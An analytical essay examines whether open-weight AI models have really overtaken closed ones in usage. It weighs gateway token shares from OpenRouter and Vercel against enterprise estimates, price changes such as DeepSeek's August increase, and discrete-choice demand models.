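In late 2025 OpenRouter carried about 5.5% as many tokens as Google's and OpenAI's APIs combined. A year later it carried about two thirds as many as Google's APIs alone. Over that year OpenRouter's token volume grew 29-fold, while that of Google's APIs grew less than fivefold. The comparison is rough because developers split text into tokens differently and may count cached tokens differently, but these differences are much too small to explain the change.

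Published estimates of OpenRouter's market share conflict partly because they measure different things. The 5% that TBPN Digest reports is a share of one developer's revenue. Activant estimates in its August 2026 report that OpenRouter carries 5–10% of the world's AI tokens.

Activant's estimate that OpenRouter processes 5–10% of the world's tokens doesn't fit its other figures. Activant says Fireworks processes 25 trillion tokens a day, roughly nine times OpenRouter's volume, which would put OpenRouter at about 2.8 trillion. If that were 5–10% of the world's tokens, the total would be between 28 and 56 trillion a day. But Google's APIs, OpenAI's APIs and Fireworks alone add up to about 78 trillion, so OpenRouter's share could have been no more than 3.6%.

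Activant's figure for OpenRouter was probably out of date. OpenRouter recorded 6 trillion tokens a day in mid-June, which would be just under 8% of the 78 trillion total. Its true share was lower, because that total leaves out Anthropic, most of the cloud companies' traffic and every chat app.

The same method gives a higher limit on OpenRouter's share for November. Google's 46 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's 21.6 trillion and the 40 trillion that Fireworks reports for customised models add up to about 108 trillion. OpenRouter's 30 trillion was therefore at most 28% of the market. An estimate of a few percent could have been right in 2025 but far too low a year later.

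### Weighting the gateways

A gateway's open-weight share can be combined with the share elsewhere to give a figure for the whole market:

M = gG + (1 − g)R

Here g is the fraction of all tokens that pass through gateways, G is the open-weight share on gateways, and R is the open-weight share everywhere else. If gateways carry 5% of all tokens and 60% of those are open-weight, and the rest of the market is 10% open-weight, then

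M = 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%

Suppose gateways handled 5% of all tokens, and open-weight models processed 60% of those tokens and 10% of the rest. Open-weight models would then have a clear majority on the gateways but only an eighth of the whole market. If their share outside the gateways were unknown, their market share could be anywhere from 3%, if nobody elsewhere used them, to 98%, if everybody elsewhere used only them. An error of ten percentage points in their share of gateway tokens would change their market share by only half a point.

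If gateways carried 28% of all tokens, the upper limit for November, the same assumptions about G and R would give an open-weight share of 24%. The possible range is still wide, from 17% to 89%.

Gateway growth can also make gateway figures misleading. If gateways grew from 5% to 25% of the market while the open-weight share stayed at 60% on gateways and 10% elsewhere, the open-weight share of the whole market would rise from 12.5% to 22.5%, but the share measured on gateways would not change. Conversely, if customers who already used DeepSeek's own API started reaching it through OpenRouter, the gateway's open-weight share would rise while the market's stayed the same.

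### Open-weight traffic that gateways miss

One reply is that gateways also miss much open-weight use, including self-hosted models, requests sent straight to inference hosts, and first-party traffic to developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Activant adds that OpenRouter does not host fine-tuned models, which make up most of Fireworks' volume.

The missing open-weight traffic is large. Fireworks reports more tokens a day on customised models than OpenRouter carries in total. Combining the Fireworks figure with the API totals from Google and OpenAI gives a rough check on the assumption that the rest of the market is 10% open-weight. If all of Google's and OpenAI's traffic goes to closed models, open-weight models process 40 trillion of the three companies' 108 trillion tokens, or 37%.

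That percentage depends heavily on Fireworks, whose published figures are hard to reconcile. If its customised traffic were half as large, the share would be 23%. Lambert expects Fireworks' total volume to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day this autumn. At 100 trillion, the share would be 60%.

The three companies are also a poor sample of the market. For 40 trillion tokens to be only 10% of the traffic outside gateways, that traffic would have to total 400 trillion a day, about 290 trillion more than the three companies' combined volume. Anthropic, the cloud companies and the chat apps may well process the other 290 trillion between them, but we can't confirm this from the published totals. Any additional open-weight traffic, such as that of other hosts, would raise the required total.

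The sceptics are right that open-weight models' share of tokens on a gateway doesn't show their share of the whole market. To support the stronger claim that their share of the market must be much lower, the sceptics need to know how much open-weight traffic the gateways miss.

### Free offers and top-ten lists

Free offers can raise a model's token count quickly. In February 2026 Kilo Code, a coding tool, gave its users free access to MiniMax M2.5 for a week, and a rival tool, Cline, ran a similar offer. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the model's weekly tokens nearly tripled to 2.45 trillion, partly because of these offers.

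The 61% in Gülen's headline is also misleading, because it covers only the ten most-used models. Chinese models in the top ten processed 5.3 trillion of that group's 8.7 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter's total that week was about 12.1 trillion, which puts their share at 44%. The full Chinese share could have been higher, up to 72% if every model outside the top ten was Chinese.

Lists of leading models can exaggerate the share of a few very popular ones. In November, according to Yicai Global, six Chinese models processed 85% of the tokens of the nine most-used models, but only 53% of OpenRouter's total. Less popular models may also have a different mix of open and closed weights.

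Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was free from 18 March to 2 April. Dirac's *Token Market Share by Lab* (2026), which reports a 60–40 majority for open-weight developers in June, excludes the model's tokens for those sixteen days because they would distort the shares. The exclusion can't have inflated the June figure, because the free period ended in April. But if Dirac counts Xiaomi as an open-weight developer, the exclusion lowers the open-weight share in late March and makes any rise from that point look steeper.

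Dirac mentions no similar adjustment for other free models, and OpenRouter's rankings still included two in September, the free versions of MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Without them, open-weight models still have a majority of the top ten's tokens. Their share falls from 63% to 59%, or from 83% to 81% if Tencent's Hy4 counts as open-weight.

Free use doesn't explain OpenRouter's overall growth either. EconoTimes reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, while spending rose 7.6-fold. These figures show that most of the new traffic came from paying customers, though the average price they paid per token was 83% lower than in January. The figures combine open and closed models, so they don't give the open-weight share of paid tokens.

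### Menlo's figures for businesses

Estimates of business usage can include purchases made directly from developers, which gateway data miss. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts open models at 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% in 2025, but only 4% of spending. Menlo, a venture capital firm, estimates total enterprise spending at $177 billion by September 2026, a figure that does not rely on the traffic of a single service.

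Menlo's figures support part of the sceptics' case. They put open models' enterprise share at 19%, far below the 56% Vercel recorded in August. But open models gained eight percentage points in a year, so the rise wasn't confined to gateways. Under the relative price formula used earlier for Vercel, a unit of open-model use in Menlo's data costs about 18% as much as a unit of closed-model use, compared with 13% on Vercel's gateway in August.

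That comparison treats Menlo's "usage" as a share of tokens, but it may be closer to a share of workloads. In that case, a small assistant could count as much as an agent that uses a thousand times as many tokens. Menlo's figures also exclude consumer use. If 19% were nevertheless the open-weight share of all tokens, and gateways carried 5% of tokens with a 60% open-weight share, the open-weight share outside gateways would be about 17%. The sceptics' example puts it at 10%.

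Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to emphasise the success of closed models. It writes that "money follows capability" and reports that Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending rose from 40% to 55%. Menlo's stake doesn't make the finding wrong, and Vercel, which has different commercial interests, estimated that Anthropic received 64% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August. The two companies disagree more about open models, which received 14% of spending on the gateway by Vercel's estimate. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter, so it stands to gain from the growth of gateways too.

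### What the publishers stand to gain

Vercel and OpenRouter both benefit when developers believe that the best model changes often, because that belief gives developers a reason to use a gateway. Neither company needs open-weight models to gain share. Vercel adds no markup to token prices, so it gains little directly from a customer's choice of model. OpenRouter takes roughly 5% of what customers spend, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, so it earns less per token when customers move to cheaper models. OpenRouter also warns on its rankings page that the figures cover only its own traffic and measure adoption rather than quality.

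Aubakirova and colleagues are less cautious in their 2025 study of OpenRouter's traffic, a joint project of the company and its investor Andreessen Horowitz. They acknowledge that the data miss some use outside the platform, but still call OpenRouter "a representative lens" because of its scale and diversity. A sample of more than 100 trillion tokens has very little random error, but its size doesn't correct for the bias from including only customers who choose a gateway.

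Databricks hosts open-weight models and sells software that companies use to control their data and AI systems. Activant argues that this software, more than raw performance, now supports Databricks' $134 billion valuation. Companies that use many models need such software more than companies that use one, so Databricks, like the gateways, benefits from the claim that customers switch models often.

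Mozilla has the clearest interest in showing that open models are popular, so its finding that closed models reach production more often is more persuasive than its finding that more developers use open ones.

Google and OpenAI publish token totals to show investors and customers that demand is growing, and they choose what to count and when to report it. OpenAI's figure of 15 billion tokens a minute was at least seven months old by late November, so the upper limit of 28% for OpenRouter's market share is probably too high.

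## Which explanation fits the timing

The four views differ on when open-weight models should gain share, which work should move to them first, and what should happen when a developer changes its prices.

| View | When the share should rise | Which work should move first | Effect of a price rise by an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prices | When the price gap widens or customers' bills grow | High-volume work where failures cost little | Customers leave for the next cheapest adequate model, open or closed |
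| Sufficient quality | Soon after the release of a model that can do new kinds of work | Work that earlier open-weight models often failed at | Small, unless the rise cancels the saving |
| Control | Gradually, or after a closed supplier withdraws a model | Work with private data or fine-tuned models | Small, because customers can change host or run the model themselves |
| Overstated figures | When gateways attract price-sensitive customers or sellers offer free access | Whatever those customers happen to do | Large on gateways, small elsewhere |

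Bills matter as well as price gaps because a switch that isn't worth the trouble at low volume can become worthwhile as volume grows.

Releases of cheap models that could do more demanding work match the timing best, but no single episode isolates one cause. Cawley reports that most traffic on Vercel's gateway runs on models less than two months old, so any comparison over a few weeks also picks up the effects of new releases.

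### The plateau of 2025

Open-weight models were already much cheaper than closed ones in 2025, but they still processed a minority of the tokens on OpenRouter. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected each model's daily tokens, hosts and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They matched the models to benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena.

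Open models averaged 21% of tokens and 4% of spending, with their share of tokens varying between 15% and 30%. Their tokens cost about 16% as much as those of closed models, and their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, were about 90% as high. *The Bifurcation in the AI Market* (Tunguz, 2025) puts the plateau slightly higher, at 22–25% of tokens, apart from a brief rise to 35% in the middle of the year.

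Nagle and Yue also compared open and closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores, and found that the open ones received 63% to 88% fewer tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding problems at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got far more use.

To estimate what customers could have saved, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less than each closed model in use in each week of summer 2025. Where one existed, they reassigned all of the closed model's tokens to it. This would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and how they chose between suitable open models. They applied the median saving of 70.6% to a $35.1 billion market, which gave unrealised savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Using a similar method, they estimated that open models were already saving customers only $350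 million to $1.23 billion.

The $24.8 billion estimate is probably too high. It assumes that an open model needs the same number of tokens for the same work, and that an open model with a higher benchmark score can do that work at least as well. Much of the usage that Nagle and Yue reassigned to open models came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1. According to Tunguz, programming made up 60% of Anthropic's usage on OpenRouter in November 2025, compared with 5% of DeepSeek's. A model can answer science questions well and still fail at a long coding task. Nagle and Yue also note that customers could have made some of the savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

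They list ten possible reasons for the low use of open models but can't measure how much each one matters. Some are reasonable concerns that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, the cost of adapting software to a new model, security, and having an established company to hold responsible. Others come from poor information. Some customers didn't know that better models existed, and some believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors.

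The plateau is evidence against a simple version of the price explanation. Open models did not reach a majority in 2025 despite a sixfold price gap, and the gap was not much wider when they did. On Vercel's gateway in August 2026, open-weight tokens cost about 13% as much as closed ones, compared with 16% on OpenRouter a year earlier. The two services have different customers and models, but the change in relative price is small compared with the rise in share.

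The plateau also counts against the idea that the figures merely reflect who uses gateways. OpenRouter's customers could already switch models easily in 2025, and Nagle and Yue think that customers elsewhere used open models even less. Selection could explain the later rise only if the kind of customer using gateways changed. That is possible, since OpenRouter's volume grew 29-fold in a year. Tracking the customers who were already there in 2025 would show whether they began to use open models more or whether newcomers raised the average.

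### DeepSeek V4 and the end of the plateau

The rise on Vercel's gateway began in May 2026. Vercel reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens went from less than 1% in April to 17% in May, almost all of it from two new models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Vercel argues that price alone could not have caused such a large shift in a month, because cheap models had always been available there without gaining a comparable share.

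DeepSeek's record on OpenRouter also suggests that capability mattered. Its share of tokens was just under 10% in January, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share*. The share fell to 5% in February and March as agentic work grew, then rose to about twice the January level after V4 was released on 24 April, mostly through agentic work. Competition from other open models caused part of the earlier fall, so DeepSeek's loss overstates the loss for open-weight models as a whole.

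The order in which work moved also fits the quality view better than the price view. DeepSeek already processed 49% of the tokens used by coding agents on Vercel's gateway in May, while its large gains in personal assistants, where a poor answer usually does little harm, came in July. If customers had been waiting only for a lower price, personal assistants should have moved at least as early. However, coding includes plenty of easy work, and a few large applications could have determined the order.

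The average price customers paid per token rose by almost 20% in May because they also bought more from Anthropic, so customers as a whole were not economising.

Still, DeepSeek changed price and quality at nearly the same time. V4 Flash launched at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, which Vercel says is 8 to 12 times cheaper than Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6. Gülen (2026) reports that within days of the launch, DeepSeek cut its price for cached input by 90% and discounted V4 Pro by 75%.

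Growing bills are another possible cause. Vercel mentions that Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shortly after the first quarter. A company like that has a new reason to switch even if the price gap hasn't changed. Customers who already spent heavily in 2025 should have moved before V4 if bills were the main cause, but waited for it if quality was. Customers' own test results from before and after the launch would also help show whether V4 passed tests that earlier cheap models had failed.

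### July's fall in the average price

The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July. Vercel held June's mix of models constant and found that the entire drop came from changes in which models customers used.

Vercel's published shares help break the fall down further. With June's average price set at 1, an open-weight token cost 0.04/0.29, or about 0.14, and a closed token cost 0.96/0.71, or about 1.35. Raising the open-weight share from 29% to 36% at those prices lowers the average by 0.07 × (1.35 − 0.14), or 8.5%. The same method gives the effect of changes within each group.

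| Change between June and July | Effect on the average price |
|---|---|
| Larger share of open-weight tokens | −8.5% |
| Cheaper mix of closed models | −7.6% |
| More expensive mix of open-weight models | +2.5% |
| Total | −13.6% |

Customers therefore moved to cheaper closed models almost as much as they moved to open-weight ones. At OpenAI, growing use of GPT-5-Nano brought the average cost of a token down to 58% of its June level. A desire to save money would explain this shift better than a desire for control or improvements in open-weight models, neither of which would account for it. Among open-weight models, however, usage shifted toward more expensive ones, mostly GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which suggests that customers there wanted quality rather than savings.

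July's figures are also evidence against the idea that price cuts triggered the move. The models' own prices had barely changed, so most customers who chose cheaper models in July could have paid the same prices for them in June. They may have needed time to test the models, or come under new pressure to save money.

A third possibility is that few existing customers switched. Total volume grew by 59%, and new applications that started on cheap models would have lowered the average even without any switching. Three quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix, but the median team's cost per token fell by only 2.9%, so large customers or new ones must account for much of the 13.6% drop. Repeating Vercel's calculation with only the applications active in both months would separate switching from growth.

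### DeepSeek's price rise

On 16 August, DeepSeek raised prices on its own service and began charging double at peak times. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* gives the prices per million output tokens.

| Model | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4 Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

Output prices therefore rose by 2.3 to 4.7 times. The price of cached input, which agents use heavily, rose more steeply. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) puts V4 Pro's peak price for cached input at 0.3 yuan per million tokens, twelve times the old price. The peak rate applies from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. Those hours are evening and night in the United States, so American businesses would mostly have paid the lower rate.

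DeepSeek's own service lost more than half of its share of OpenRouter's tokens in August. Daily figures in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) average 4.6% of all tokens for 1–15 August and 2.1% for 17–31 August. The service's token count fell by about a third, from roughly 455 billion to 305 billion a day. Its share fell further because OpenRouter's total was growing. After DeepSeek released the cheaper V4.1 Flash on 10 September, the service's share averaged 3.0% for the rest of the month.

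However, most use of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter ran on other companies' hardware. In the week to 6 September, the two versions of V4 Flash processed 17.6 trillion tokens across all hosts, according to OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's own service processed about 2.6 trillion. At least 85% of V4 Flash's tokens therefore ran on other hosts, which could keep their prices low. Traffic to both versions was unchanged from the week before. Similarly, SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that interest in DeepSeek's own service was weakening while use of its R1 and V3 models on other hosts grew rapidly.

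Use of open-weight models as a whole kept growing after the price rise. Their share on Vercel's gateway reached a record 62% on 22 August, six days later, and had passed 70% by the October index, as heise online reported. Customers who wanted another cheap model could choose from several open-weight ones. In the week to 6 September, use of Tencent's Hy4 preview on OpenRouter grew nearly fivefold and use of GLM 5.3 Flash doubled.

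These results fit the price view well. Traffic left the seller that raised its prices, but customers could switch without giving up open-weight models. Customers of Google's closed Gemini models also avoided paying more when they could keep using a model they were happy with. Gemini 3.5 Flash launched in May at a higher price than Gemini 3.0 Flash, and by the end of the month it had only 7% of the tokens in its family, while the older model had 90%.

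Several other changes could have affected DeepSeek's share at the same time:

- An improved V4 Flash came out on 31 July. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 40 for the April version. People trying it out may have raised traffic in early August, which would make the later fall look larger.
- DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August, three days before the price rise.
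- Demand for computing was outrunning supply, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. DeepSeek may have been unable to serve all the requests it received.
- OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts, so it would have moved some requests away from DeepSeek without any decision by a customer.

Hourly data for each model and host would separate most of these causes. DeepSeek's price doubles at 9 a.m. in Beijing and halves at noon, while the model's quality stays the same. If traffic to DeepSeek's own service fell more between those hours than it did before 16 August, and rose on other hosts, price would be the likely reason. Limiting the data to customers who choose their own host would exclude traffic changes caused by the router.

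Price cuts can have large effects too. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that after Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra became available for free on OpenRouter, token volume rose by about 150% in a week. Much of that use might disappear if customers had to pay, as sceptics of the usage figures would expect.

But the move to cheaper models in August also happened outside gateways. In Ramp data reported by Fortune, the most advanced models lost share among American businesses over the same weeks. The top 1% of spenders also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% that month. Ramp's figures don't separate open-weight models from cheap closed ones, so they are better evidence for the price view than for a shift to open weights.

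### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and within four days it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 on Vercel's gateway. A US export-control directive took effect on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July. If customers value models that nobody can withdraw, the suspension should have pushed some of them towards open weights.

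Spending shifted mainly between closed developers that month, according to Vercel. Anthropic's share fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. OpenAI's share of tokens fell at the same time, so customers were sending it less but more expensive work. Some of that work might otherwise have gone to Fable 5. But Anthropic's share of spending was also 61% in April, so the suspension may not have caused the fall in June.

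Open-weight models stayed below 4% of spending in June, but users could still have moved work to them from Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. GLM 5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, which cost half as much as Fable 5 for output, so GLM 5.2 cost roughly a tenth as much as Fable 5. Fable 5 received 13.2% of spending in July. At that share, the work it lost during its 18 days offline in June would have been worth about 8% of that month's spending. Moving all of that work to GLM 5.2 would have added only about 0.8 percentage points to the open-weight share of spending.

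Fable 5 regained its earlier volume in July with mostly new teams, but the original teams may not have left. If 100 teams used the model in June and 1,000 used it in July, 90% of July's teams would be new even if all 100 original teams came back.

The open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 explain that growth more directly than the suspension does, although the timing would also fit customers who had become cautious and needed a few weeks to act. Anthropic's share of spending rose back to 65% in the same month, so customers as a whole were not avoiding Anthropic after its model disappeared. They had little reason to on a gateway, where they could easily replace a missing model.

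To find out which models replaced Fable 5, Vercel could look at the next 18 days of requests from teams that used it between 9 and 12 June. To test whether losing Fable 5 had a lasting effect, Vercel could compare those teams' use of open-weight models in August with that of similar teams that had used only Opus 4.8 and so had not lost a model.

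## What usage shares can and cannot show about capability

The usage figures support two opposite conclusions about how good open-weight models are. Customers sent most of their tokens on Vercel's gateway to open-weight models in August 2026, which could mean that those models had become about as capable as closed ones. But closed models still received 86% of the spending, which could mean that cheaper models couldn't do the same work, since customers would otherwise not have paid for closed ones.

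Vercel's report on July traffic offers support for both. It describes GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 as the first open-weight models to take on a meaningful share of the work that used to go to closed developers. But it also calls the premium customers pay for Anthropic's models "the gap between what the cheap tier can do" and what those customers need.

### How a token share can rise while the gap stays the same

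Suppose 70% of tokens are used for simple tasks, such as sorting support messages, and every buyer picks the cheapest model that can do the job. If open-weight models are cheaper than closed models but can do only these tasks, they process 70% of the tokens. Their share is the same whether the best closed model is slightly better or ten times better, because buyers with simple tasks don't benefit from the extra ability.

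*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) similarly assumes that each buyer has a minimum quality and pays for a model only if it reaches that level. Let F(q) be the fraction of tokens used for work whose minimum quality is q or lower. The open-weight share in the example is then F(q_o), where q_o is the quality of the best open-weight model. The formula does not include the quality of the best closed model. A rising share could mean that open-weight models improved, or that more of the work became simple.

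Customers buy much less capability than they could. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, matched OpenRouter's token counts to scores on the Artificial Analysis index. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7, but the median token came from a model scoring 0.44, and about nine in ten tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. These scores measure the models customers chose, which may be more capable than the work required.

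New work can also raise the open-weight share. Suppose a gateway carries 100 units of traffic, 40 of them on open-weight models. Customers then add 100 units of simple work, all on open-weight models. The open-weight share rises from 40% to 70% (140 of 200 units), although nobody has switched models and no model has improved.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some model launches on OpenRouter mostly drew use away from existing models, while others attracted new use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other leading models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, seems to have attracted new use. The comparison covers only about 20 days on either side of each launch, so a large new application that arrived in the same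 weeks could distort it.

In Vercel's July figures, the open-weight share rose from 29% to 36%, which could have happened without any customers switching models. Volume grew by 59%, so the share would have risen this much if open-weight models had handled 48% of the new work. Some customers did switch, but the total doesn't show how many.

August is a stricter test of whether closed models' token volume fell. The open-weight share rose from 36% to 56%, so closed models as a group processed fewer tokens than before unless total volume grew by at least 45%.

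The number of tokens per task matters too. If customers split their tasks evenly, but open-weight models use three times as many tokens for each one, the open-weight token share is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. More generally, if T is the token share and k is the number of tokens an open-weight model uses per task for each token a closed model uses, the open-weight share of tasks is

x = T / [T + k(1 − T)]

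August's T was 56%. If k was 3, open-weight models did only 30% of the tasks that month. The Databricks coding test implied a ratio of about three for GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. But customers may give closed models the longest jobs. If the average closed task used three times as many tokens as the average open-weight one, open-weight models did 79% of the tasks.

High token use can be a sign of weakness, when a model needs more tokens for the same task, or of strength, when customers trust it with longer work, as they did with Kimi K3. Both effects raise the open-weight token share.

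### The demand equation

Economists have a standard way to relate market shares to quality and price. It assumes that each buyer compares the options and picks the one with the highest overall value, or utility. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, showed how to work backwards from market shares to the average utility of each product. For one open-weight model and one closed model, the simplest version is

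ln(s_o/s_c) = β(q_o − q_c) − α(p_o − p_c) + ξ

- s_o and s_c are the fractions of choices that go to the open-weight and the closed model. The natural logarithm of their ratio is zero when the two are equal and negative when the closed model leads.
- q_o and q_c are the models' quality on a common scale, such as benchmark points.
- β is the value buyers place on one more point of quality.
- p_o and p_c are the prices, for example in dollars per million tokens.
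- α is how strongly buyers respond to a price difference of one dollar.
- ξ is the net effect of everything else that makes buyers favour one model, such as reputation or habit. It is negative if these things favour the closed model. Researchers don't observe it.

The derivation is short, and Caltech's *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand*, a set of lecture notes, gives it in full. The utility that buyer i gets from model j is

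U_ij = βq_j − αp_j + ξ_j + ε_ij

where ε_ij is the buyer's personal taste, which varies at random. Call the first three terms δ_j. If the tastes follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the fraction of buyers who choose model j is exp(δ_j) divided by the sum of exp(δ) over all the options. Dividing the open-weight fraction by the closed one cancels that sum, and taking logarithms leaves the equation above, with ξ equal to ξ_o − ξ_c.

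The 2025 data on OpenRouter show why the equation cannot be solved from shares. Nagle and Yue found that open models had about 21% of tokens. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, gives their average prices as $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Treating each group as a single model and tokens as choices, the left side is ln(0.21/0.79), or −1.32, and the price difference is −$1.63. Rearranging gives

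β(q_o − q_c) = −1.32 − 1.63α − ξ

The right side has two unknowns, and different values for them lead to opposite conclusions.

| Response to price, α | Other preferences, ξ | β(q_o − q_c) | Implied quality of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −1.65 | Worse |
| 1 | 0 | −2.95 | Much worse |
| 1 | −2.95 | 0 | Equal |
| 1 | −4 | +1.05 | Better |

All four rows fit the same shares and prices exactly. Even if a researcher knew that the first row was correct, the size of the gap would depend on β. A value of −1.65 means a gap of 16.5 benchmark points if β is 0.1 per point, but only 3.3 points if β is 0.5.

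One approach is to measure quality separately and treat what is left over as ξ. Nagle and Yue did roughly this and found 63% to 88% lower usage for open models, a leftover effect between −1.0 and −2.1. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they let benchmark scores affect usage differently for open and closed models. Demirer and colleagues, who found open models about 87% cheaper at the same benchmark score, give two possible reasons for their low use. The benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, in which case part of the leftover effect belongs in q. Buyers may also value open models less because of factors such as weaker brands, privacy worries and less customer support, and that part belongs in ξ.

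Changes in share can be more informative than levels, because anything that stays constant cancels out. On Vercel's gateway, ln(s_o/s_c) rose from −0.90 in June to 0.24 in August. If prices, tastes and ξ had stayed the same, the whole increase of 1.14 would come from open-weight models gaining on closed ones in quality. But average prices changed, new customers arrived, and ξ shifts as companies finish testing a model or approve a supplier. Token shares also depend on tokens per task, which adds the term ln(k). If k had tripled over the summer, this term alone would have added 1.10.

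The equation also wrongly assumes that a new product takes users from all existing products in proportion to their shares. In an example from Caltech's notes, half of a city's commuters walk and half take a red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the equation predicts that a third of commuters will use each option, although in reality half would still walk. Similarly, if an open-weight model and a closed model each had half of all use, the equation would predict that adding a near-copy of the open-weight model would raise the open-weight share to two thirds. Actual AI use doesn't always follow the equation's assumption, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost all of its use from its predecessor. More elaborate versions of the equation group similar products, but they need more data.

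### What price variation would be needed

Comparing models with different prices gives a misleading estimate of α, because better models usually cost more. Caltech's notes describe a 1989 study of medical scanners in which buyers appeared to prefer higher prices, probably because the expensive machines had advantages that the data didn't record.

Berry's solution is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes a product's price without changing how much buyers want the product. It also has to affect competing products differently. For cars, wages in Michigan would not work, because they are the same for every brand in the comparison. A rise in chip rents would not work either if it affected every AI company equally, but it could work if it affected the hosts of open-weight models and not Anthropic or OpenAI.

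The best price variation so far comes from open models sold by several hosts. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model day by day, using 32,539 observations. Without controlling for the model, they found that a 1% higher price was associated with 0.55% fewer tokens. After they controlled for the model, the host's usual popularity and daily changes in demand for the model, the figure doubled to 1.11%.

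But this estimate comes from choices among hosts of the same model, so it is not α for a choice between open and closed models. Changing host is much less risky than changing model. Hosts also differ in more than price. Demirer and colleagues found that in 14% of the hosts' daily records, the speed was more than five times that of the slowest host for the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found large differences in delay, context length and error handling. A host may cut its price because its service is slow. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many requests, so some of the measured response to price comes from the router rather than from customers.

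Closed models provide almost no such variation. In an average week of the study, prices changed for 0.9% of closed-model tokens, compared with 10.5% of open-model tokens, and different sellers of a closed model nearly always charged the same. When a closed developer changes its price, it often releases a new model at the same time. DeepSeek raised its price sharply in August, but it was short of computing power, so high demand may have caused the increase.

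A gateway could create the price variation it needs by offering discounts at random. Suppose OpenRouter had given a random tenth of its customers 20% off closed models in 2025, and the open share of their tokens had fallen from 21% to 19%. The discount is worth $0.37 per million tokens, and ln(s_o/s_c) would have fallen by 0.125, so α would be about 0.34 per dollar. The non-price preference for closed models would then have been worth about $5.57 per million tokens. That is three times their price, so open models would have remained a minority even if they had been free.

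The experiment would measure the combined value of everything that closed models offer, but it wouldn't separate ability from reputation. For that, customers would have to use models without knowing who made them, which has happened occasionally. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name Optimus Alpha before its official release, but the model was free at the time, so a change in use after OpenAI revealed the name could be due to the price. Any result would also apply only to the gateway's own customers, and OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's monthly tokens, according to *AI Premium* by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu.

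### What the closed premium contains

Closed models can keep a high share of spending even after much of the work has moved to open-weight models. Suppose customers spend $100 on closed models, then move half of the work to open-weight models at an eighth of the price. They now spend $50 on closed models and $6.25 on open-weight ones, so the closed share of spending is still 89%.

The premium can also widen without any change in the closed models or their prices. Anthropic's average price per token was 3.4 times that of other developers in June and 4.4 times in July. Vercel's figures for spending, tokens and average price imply that an Anthropic token cost about the same in both months, while the average token from other developers became about a quarter cheaper. Customers had moved to cheap models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5-Nano. Vercel attributes part of the increase in the ratio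 to the return of Claude Fable 5, which probably kept Anthropic's average price from falling.

The average price of a closed developer's tokens can also rise because some customers leave, even if its models have not improved. In the economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, customers who gain little from AI switch to a cheap open-source model when one appears, while those who gain most stay with the premium one. The closed developer's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. If the customers who leave were mostly buying the developer's cheaper models, the average price of its remaining tokens rises.

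Customers may also pay the premium for reasons other than ability:

- **Brand.** Nagle and Yue compare the choice of a well-known AI company to the old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. A manager who picks an unfamiliar model takes the blame if it fails.
- **Habit.** Activant Capital describes teams that don't know which model suits a task and so default to the most powerful one, with little regard for cost. It reports that one company ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in a single month after failing to set limits.
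- **Compliance.** A closed developer may already have the security audits and contracts that a customer needs. Nagle told Eastwood that reliability, regulatory and security concerns are easier to settle with closed models.
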